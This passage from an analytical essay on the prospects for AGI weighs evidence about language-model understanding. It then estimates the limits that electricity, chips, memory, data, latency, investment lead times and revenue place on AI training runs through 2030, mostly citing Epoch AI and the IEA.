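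The best evidence on the other side comes from inside the models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They could then work out from the network's internal activity which pieces stood on which squares. When they changed this activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it. The model had learned something like an internal board and was using it to predict moves.

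Like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, this is strong evidence against the claim that language models only repeat patterns of words. It does not show that a model represents everything it talks about equally well. Othello has 64 squares and simple rules, so a representation of the board is compact and extremely useful for predicting moves, whereas the meaning of an awkward silence at dinner is much harder to represent.

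A model can also have part of a good representation. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often correctly identified which action had caused a change but failed to infer a rule for the whole game. They also mistook the games for others from their training. Both models scored below 0.5%. It was reasonable then to say that they did not understand the games, but by September it was no longer reasonable to say this of Astra. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and varies by subject, so the question of whether language models understand has no single answer.

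Someone who holds the internal reading of understanding may not accept even this. Searle would say that an accurate board inside a network is only more symbols. No score on ARC or at Epoch can refute that objection. But the objection does not imply that machines will fail at any particular task, so it gives no reason to expect progress towards behavioural AGI to stop.

### Closed gaps and open ones

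Closing one gap is evidence about the others mainly when they share a cause. *Deep Learning with Python* attributes several failures to one cause, the nature of curve fitting, and says that scaling had brought no progress on any of them. If that were right, models built from trained networks should have kept failing at new puzzles. Their success on ARC therefore also weakens the book's other predictions about what such networks can never do. It hardly affects the argument that a model with fixed weights cannot learn a job over several months, because that argument has a different basis.

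The gaps that have closed are also not a random sample of all gaps. Developers make the fastest progress where they can generate endless practice problems and check the answers automatically, as with puzzles, games and code, so the gaps that remain may be the hardest to close. Sceptics have repeatedly called a task impossible for machines and then seen a machine do it. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such claim, but it cannot show that no hard problem remains.

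Even if an idea is missing, people may find it. In the simple model of Bostrom's two conditions, a 2 percent chance of success each year gave a probability of about 86 percent that AGI ever arrives. If a missing idea cuts the yearly chance to 0.5 percent and the other values stay the same, that probability falls to about 68 percent, because research has to continue for much longer before it succeeds.

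## Electricity, chips, data and communication delays as limits on training

Even if present methods need no essential new idea, AGI may need far larger training runs than any so far. A larger run needs more electricity, chips and data, and its chips must exchange results fast enough for the run to finish within months. Failure to meet any of these requirements could stop scaling. Whether that would also stop AGI depends on how much training compute AGI takes, which nobody knows. Limits that eased slowly would only delay AGI, but if they always kept training runs below the amount needed, scaling could not produce it.

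### Four ceilings for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of the four limits would allow by 2030, mostly by extending suppliers' plans and forecasts. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that figure was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would bring it to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

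| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Electricity, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Runs of up to about nine months on networks like those of 2024 |

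An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

The lowest of these limits determines how large a training run can be. The analysis concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity was likely to run short first, followed by chips. The ranges are wide because many of the inputs are informed guesses, such as the share of the world's chips that one company can obtain. For data, the top of the range is more than 3,000 times the bottom.

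### How much electricity a run needs

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it for 72 days with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI put the figure at 1,700 watts once it had included the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The whole cluster therefore needed

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

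A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. It would not need 5,000 times the power, for these reasons:

- Chips were doing about 28 percent more work per watt each year, which makes them about 4 times as efficient by 2030.
- Developers were starting to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the work per watt.
- Training runs were getting about 20 percent longer each year. By 2030 they would last about 3 times as long, so the same work could proceed at a third of the speed.

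Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, and the power needed is

P = 27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

The United States has enough electricity for such a training run, but it's hard to deliver that much to one customer. The run would need only a small part of the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023. However, all the country's data centres together drew only about 20 GW in 2024, and even the factories that use the most power, such as aluminium smelters, rarely need much more than 1 GW.

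The reduction in power from longer runs is less certain than the reductions from better chips and shorter number formats. Those two save energy, while a longer run spreads the same energy over more days. If developers kept their runs at 72 days, the 2030 run would need 27 MW × 5,000 / 8, or about 17 GW. They have a good reason to keep runs short, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date before it is finished. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

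### One campus or several

A 5 GW campus would use as much power as the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, could draw in 2024. Building it beside a power station would not secure enough power, because only 27 American stations had a capacity above 2.5 GW and their owners had already promised much of the output to other customers. Epoch AI therefore expected single campuses to reach between 1 and 5 GW by 2030.

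Developers can also split a training run between sites. Software divides the data into batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. Each site can process part of a batch and send the others its proposed adjustments. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres this way.

The distance between sites limits training surprisingly little. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking sites across the United States, and each adjustment to the model takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still include about 240 million adjustments. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that is enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP of training.

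The amount of traffic is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has 16 trillion parameters and each update takes one byte per parameter. A single high-end network switch from 2024 would need about five seconds to pass on one update, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can use many switches in parallel, and better ones were being developed. Epoch AI estimated that the links it expected by 2030 would raise the limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Most of that range is above the limit set by electricity.

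By 2030, one company might gather about 8 GW this way for a single training run. American data centres had a total capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and at 15 percent growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The 8 GW estimate assumes that the best-supplied company holds a third of that 30 GW and puts 80 percent of its share into one run.

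This estimate is fragile because the 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead, it would reach 71 GW and leave 11 GW for AI. At 20 percent, it would reach 119 GW and leave 59 GW. The real range could be wider, because cloud companies may give AI the power they had planned for other uses, and a company with enough money could pay for new power stations. Connecting those stations to customers is harder, since new transmission lines typically take about a decade.

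### Chips, packaging and memory

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Twenty million of them sustaining 40 percent of that speed would finish a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in just under five months. Epoch AI's central estimate was that in 2030 one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, after allowing for rivals' share and for the chips needed to answer customers' questions.

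An AI chip is several chips in one package. The logic chip does the arithmetic, but it can work only as fast as numbers reach it, and ordinary memory is too slow. Manufacturers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic chip. The amount of memory also matters. At one byte each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and its newer B300 has 288, so just holding the weights takes eight H200s or four B300s, and training needs more memory than that.

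The logic and memory then have to be joined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that contains thousands of short, dense connections. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections into the space, so a shortage of this advanced packaging delays finished chips even when logic and memory are plentiful.

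Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 they used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A designer that needs more logic can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. Memory and packaging have few other buyers to outbid, so making more AI chips requires more factories.

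TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints, capacity grew by about 160 percent in 2024 and almost 90 percent in 2025. The 2024 analysis assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, a range that was, if anything, too low for packaging.

As packaging became easier to get during 2025, memory became the main shortage. The newest chips carry much more of it, and the four designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in the second half of the year. Some of that supply had previously gone to China, where Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone, shortly before American export controls closed the market. All three large suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have now effectively sold out. According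 to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52 percent of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63 percent by late 2025.

Logic chips may be the next constraint, though their supply is less tight than that of memory. Nvidia's next generation of chips moves to a more advanced manufacturing process, and AI will take up a larger share of the factories that can run it. If TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI until 2030 and nothing else were scarce, the limit that chip supply places on training would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

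### When the text runs out

The amount of data a run needs follows from two rules. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. And according to the Chinchilla scaling law, a given amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens for each parameter, so N = D/20. Together they give

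C = 0.3 × D²

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as much as the largest training sets known in 2024. That much text would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the size the trend implies for 2030.

The text could run out sooner than this suggests. Many developers train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 500 trillion in about three and a half years, so developers would use up the public text around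 2028.

Pictures and video could add to the supply of training data. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image and each second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, they add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the web's text. But the 2024 analysis gave a range of 2 to 290 tokens for each, so this total is little more than a guess. It is also unclear how much a model would learn about subjects like law or programming from pictures and video.

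Developers can also train on the same data repeatedly. The highest estimates of text and images on the internet add up to about 6 quadrillion tokens, which might double by 2030. If developers then discard 80 percent as junk and train on the rest ten times, they have the equivalent of more than 20 quadrillion tokens. Training compute grows with the square of the data, so the ten passes alone raise the ceiling on compute a hundredfold. That figure is surely too high, because a model learns less from its tenth pass over a page than from a new page of the same quality.

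Synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves, could remove the limit on training data altogether. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. The current model's ordinary answers would be poor training data. But if it reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute on each answer, the answers improve by about as much as if the model had been trained with ten times the compute. The developer can then train the new model on them. Epoch AI estimates that producing the data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. That increase is large but not impossible. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as it did to train the network.

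Training a model on an earlier model's answers works well when a computer can check the answers and throw out the wrong ones. Without a reliable check, the new model also trains on the earlier model's mistakes, and its abilities may stagnate or decline.

Reinforcement learning loosens the data limit even more. The developer supplies a problem with a checkable answer, the model tries it many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A small set of problems can produce an enormous amount of data this way. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material in the reasoning training of its R1 model, from which the model generated trillions of tokens, more than 10,000 times as much.

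Developers will probably run out of human text before they run out of useful data. Good problems and reliable ways to mark the answers then become scarce. Mathematics and programming have plenty of both, but nobody can automatically check whether a manager handled a resignation well. Another model can mark the answers, but the model being trained then learns to give answers that score well, including ones that were marked wrongly. AGI would also have to handle tasks that are hard to mark, so this shortage may matter for longer than the shortage of text.

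### Why batch size sets a speed limit

With unlimited chips, electricity and data, a run would still take time, because some of its steps have to happen in order. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Every batch has to pass forwards through all the layers to produce predictions and then backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. The next batch can't begin until the weights have changed. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

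T = (D / B) × n × t

where D is the number of tokens in the training data, B the number in each batch, n the number of layers, and t the minimum time per layer.

Epoch AI estimated that one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the exchange of results between a server's eight chips. Each layer requires four multiplications in a row and processes every batch twice, so the time per layer, t, is about 110 microseconds.

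These delays hardly matter for a 2024 model. Training a 100-layer model on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million, requires 250,000 batches. Each batch takes at least 11 milliseconds, so the minimum training time is about 46 minutes. Real runs take months because there are too few chips.

The minimum training time grows quickly with model size, since a larger model needs more data and usually more layers. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens, needs more than 230 million batches, so a nine-month run has only about a tenth of a second for each. That is enough for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds each, the slightly higher figure that Epoch AI used for this estimate. Such a run takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP and is the largest that fits into nine months in this calculation. Delays between servers lower the limit, since a run that large needs far more than eight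 chips to work on the same multiplication.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but they help only up to a point. The adjustment from each batch is an estimate of the best direction, like the result of an opinion poll. Polling 2,000 people instead of 1,000 makes the result noticeably more accurate, but polling 4 million instead of 2 million changes almost nothing. Beyond the "critical batch size", additional tokens in a batch are mostly wasted. This size probably grows with the model. Epoch AI assumed that it grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, which is partly why its ceiling extends to 10^32 FLOP. Engineers could raise the ceiling further by connecting chips more directly or by using models with fewer layers.

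Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds another delay, because developers can't score an attempt until the model finishes it. If each attempt takes a day, a 100-day training run has time for only about 100 successive rounds of learning, however many attempts run in parallel. Developers can ease this limit by training on attempts that began with slightly older weights. The delay could still matter a great deal when training models for jobs that last months.

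### The projection against 2025 and 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the record of a year earlier and ahead of the fourfold annual trend. Not every flagship model has been larger than the last. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI chose to use less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could improve the model faster by other means and was under time pressure from competitors. On this account, the reduction was not caused by a shortage of compute.

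Developers seldom publish these figures now, so the real record is probably higher. According to Epoch AI, one site had the computing power of 200,000 H100s by February 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, that site could complete a run of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. The fourfold trend should reach roughly the same figure by the end of 2026.

Later forecasts of the electricity needed agree fairly well with the 2024 forecast of 6 GW. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) predicted that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The upper end is close to the 17 GW that follows if runs stop getting longer, which they give as the main reason demand might exceed the old trend. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects a run of 10^29 FLOP to draw about 10 GW. It also expects a machine that draws 9 GW, based on data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*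 (2025), which found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. These forecasts are weaker confirmation than they seem, because one research group made them all from overlapping data. They also mostly describe how much power developers will want if trends continue. *Scaling Intelligence* states that it does not establish whether anyone can supply that much.

Construction is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 824. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add at least a fifth. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts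 in 2028. With overheads, that is about 2.7 gigawatts, which is within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the 2024 analysis expected from a single campus by 2030.

Colossus 2 ranks second in electricity but first in computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) rates it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so each one takes about 630 watts, or between 750 and 900 with overheads. Llama's cluster took 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent, including overheads. Efficiency has roughly doubled in a little over two years, and the fourfold efficiency gain used in the power calculation looks well within reach.

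If SpaceXAI devoted all of Colossus 2 to one run for five months at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would reach about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is already above the lower end of the 2030 ceiling for a single campus. In practice, companies divide their sites among many jobs.

There are signs that growth will slow. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the record would reach almost 4 GW by mid-2028, well above what Fairwater will have. A 10 GW training run in 2030 would need about four sites of Fairwater's size, so the techniques for splitting a run across sites will probably have to work at full scale.

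### Grid delays and the world's electricity

According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected increase. The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and some will never be built.

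The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reported that data centres used almost 20 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Even so, the agency barely changed its 2030 forecast from the year before, because it expected bottlenecks to hold back the extra demand. Some of these bottlenecks come from paperwork and planning. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide. These include wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as data centres, so the size of the queue does not measure a shortage of power. The agency thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects fairly soon.

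Developers who can't wait are building their own power stations. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that on-site gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 GW by 2030. That would be enough for several 6 GW training runs, although gas turbines are now scarce too.

The slower growth that the IEA expects would leave little room for the 6 GW training run that the trend implies. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If these centres also account for three quarters of an increase of about 500 terawatt-hours across all data centres, they will use roughly 560 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 64 GW. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power for all purposes at the end of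 2025. The same share in 2030 would give it between 6 and 10 GW on average, so it could power the run only by setting aside most of its other work for months, including much of the service it sells. A developer with a larger share would find this easier, and the leading companies' shares are growing.

### Memory first, then power

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on training at the end of 2026. Suppliers have sold out, and both Epoch AI and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* project that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Electricity is a close second, and comes first where grids are crowded. But a company that cannot get a grid connection can generate its own power from gas, move to another state or split its training run between sites. There is no comparable way around a lack of memory, because every leading AI chip needs it and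 only three companies make it in quantity. The 2024 analysis ranked electricity ahead of chips partly because it covered 2030, and that ranking may still prove right for the end of the decade, when new memory factories will have opened.

Neither shortage has visibly stopped training runs from getting larger yet, partly because a single run uses only a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest runs used about 2.5 percent of installed AI computing power while they lasted. But training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and installed computing power by only 2.3, so each new record run took a larger share.

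That can't go on for long, because at 4.5-fold growth a single run would need about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2030, or about 35 percent if runs also became 15 percent longer each year. The 2024 analysis had assumed that one run could get between 16 and 40 percent. Serving customers requires the same chips, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. So even if the memory shortage ends on schedule, the growth of training runs will probably have to slow to that of the chip supply around the end of the decade.

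Electricity sets a similar limit a few years later. The power used by the largest training runs has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If a run in 2030 draws 6 GW and that growth continues, a run in 2036 would need more electricity than the United States generated in 2023. Long before then, training compute will have to grow more slowly, or the efficiency of chips and methods will have to improve much faster than it has so far.

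## Money and construction times

Someone has to pay for chips, buildings and power lines long before the model that uses them earns anything. Investors could therefore slow the growth of computing power before shortages of electricity or memory do. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, predicted that investors would soon slow it. They cited investors' caution and lead time, which is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and having a model that uses it.

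### Why investors move in steps

Investors don't know what 1,000 times as much compute would earn. If they were certain it would repay its cost, they could order all of it at once. Edelman and Ho doubt the result of one economic model, GATE, which implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

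Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting model is on sale, see what it earns, and only then decide about the next increase. This protects them from an enormous mistake, but it also means that progress can go no faster than the lead time allows. Lead times grow with the size of the project, because larger projects run into slower kinds of work:

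| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new, cutting-edge chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

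The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

Some entries are optimistic. Large American power stations have taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho chose a figure near the low end because they expect AI companies to pay for speed. Their estimate for a chip factory includes about three years of construction, as at TSMC's Arizona site, plus time for permits. Federal environmental reviews alone averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018.

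### From 2030 to 2035

In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had at least $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars after a little over five years, around 2030:

$15 billion × 2.2^5.3 ≈ $1 trillion

Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

That is a longer delay than their rule might suggest. A trillion dollars is only 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion, so adding one year for each would give a date of about 2032. But the delays accumulate, since a longer lead time slows every later round of investment. Suppose that a company multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round, that a round takes one year at first, and that it takes a year longer for each tenfold increase. Annual growth is then

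g = 2.2^(1/(1 + x))

where x is the number of tenfold increases so far. By the time the company has $150 billion worth of compute, a round takes two years and growth has fallen to about 1.5-fold a year. In this simple model the company reaches a trillion dollars after about ten years, which agrees with Edelman and Ho's date.

They are unsure how large the effect is. They start from about a year per tenfold increase, but later treat eight months as the expected figure and call four months plausible. In the simple model, eight months gives a date of about 2034, and four months gives 2032.

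Edelman and Ho also list ways the argument could fail. Investors might not have to wait for sales if better benchmarks could predict what a model will earn. Builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. A government could pay for everything up front, developers could apply for permits before they have the money, and AI or robots might speed up design and construction. They still expect a slowdown, but say it would affect a company's total compute before its training runs, which could keep growing for another year or two if the company gave them a greater share of that compute.

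### The prediction in 2026

Spending by the two leading developers has so far accelerated. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year.

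Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This resembles the slowdown Edelman and Ho predicted, but it began before their prediction, and the sixfold growth came from a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth has shown some signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

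OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows because they mostly rent it and are taking a larger share of that supply. Much of the construction time had passed before they signed contracts, because cloud companies were already building data centres for customers in general. This can continue only until the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips.

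Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt since raised for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments.

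Broadcom, which profits from the sale of these chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt, but demanded 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect and that the borrower repays last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which seems right for 2026. But Broadcom's promise is most reliable if Anthropic gets into trouble alone. If demand for AI collapsed everywhere, Broadcom's own sales would fall, and so would the price of the used chips that serve as collateral.

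One year is also a short time in which to test a prediction about the next ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by Greg Brockman that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Edelman and Ho put the point at which a developer needs new chip factories, and the lead time rises to four or five years, much higher, at $300 billion.

### Where the money comes from

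Four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how their plans for capital spending, or money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, changed during the year:

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
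| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

Microsoft had planned in July to spend $175 billion but cut this by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. It had the money but could not spend it on time, which is a small example of what Edelman and Ho describe. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

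Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle had grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their cash from operations had grown 23 percent a year. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald's four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70 percent less than a year earlier.

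A company can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow. When Alphabet buys a server, it pays at once, but its accountants spread the cost over about six years, so it can report a healthy profit in the same quarter. Profitable companies can also borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reported that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares.

But a company that relies on outside money has to keep its funders convinced. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worries about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The fall has not changed anyone's plans so far. Companies have told investors that they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely.

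### Will revenue justify the spending?

OpenAI is the most worrying case. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. If revenue had kept growing like that, the company might have expected to break even before long.

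In December, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue (a year's revenue estimated from recent sales) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped for. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion round of fundraising. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion in November when it first sold shares to the public, in the largest offering of its kind.

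The optimistic case rests on how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is somewhat high because Anthropic counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share, but this accounting difference cannot explain such fast growth.

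You and Bye argue that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not started using them. If combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if progress stops then. Customers also seem to want more computing power than they can get. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, although newer chips do more work for the same money.

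By a rough calculation, one year of the four companies' spending at the 2026 rate has to bring in about $170 billion a year in revenue. This assumes that they spend $740 billion and divide it as Alphabet does, with 65 percent going on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings and equipment that last 20 years on average. Replacing all this as it wears out costs about $93 billion a year, and an 8 percent return for investors adds $59 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so running costs add another $18 billion.

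You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. That would roughly cover spending in 2026, but not in 2025 and 2027 as well, and AI developers must also pay salaries and other bills. However, some of the new data centres will serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers. The investment looks reasonable if AI revenue triples again, but very poor if it stays flat.

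OpenAI's two flat months are a weak reason to doubt another tripling. Insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and disappointed customers can buy another company's model. A similar pause at Anthropic would be much stronger evidence that demand is running out.

### How long spending can keep growing

Even very profitable spending can't grow at the present rate for long. As of May, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). That means they spent about $410 billion in 2025.

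The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a tenth of it is $12 trillion. The number of years n until the four companies spend that much follows from

740 × 1.8^n = 12,000

n = ln(12,000/740) / ln(1.8) ≈ 4.7

At the same rate of growth, the four companies' spending would reach a tenth of world output in about 2031 and a third two years later. A third is more than the world currently invests in everything, including housing, roads and factories, which comes to about a quarter of its output.

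Growth in spending must therefore slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger. Even if world output grew by 30 percent a year, about ten times its normal rate, the companies' spending would reach a tenth of it in between eight and nine years. The economy would have to grow by about 80 percent a year to support such growth in spending indefinitely.

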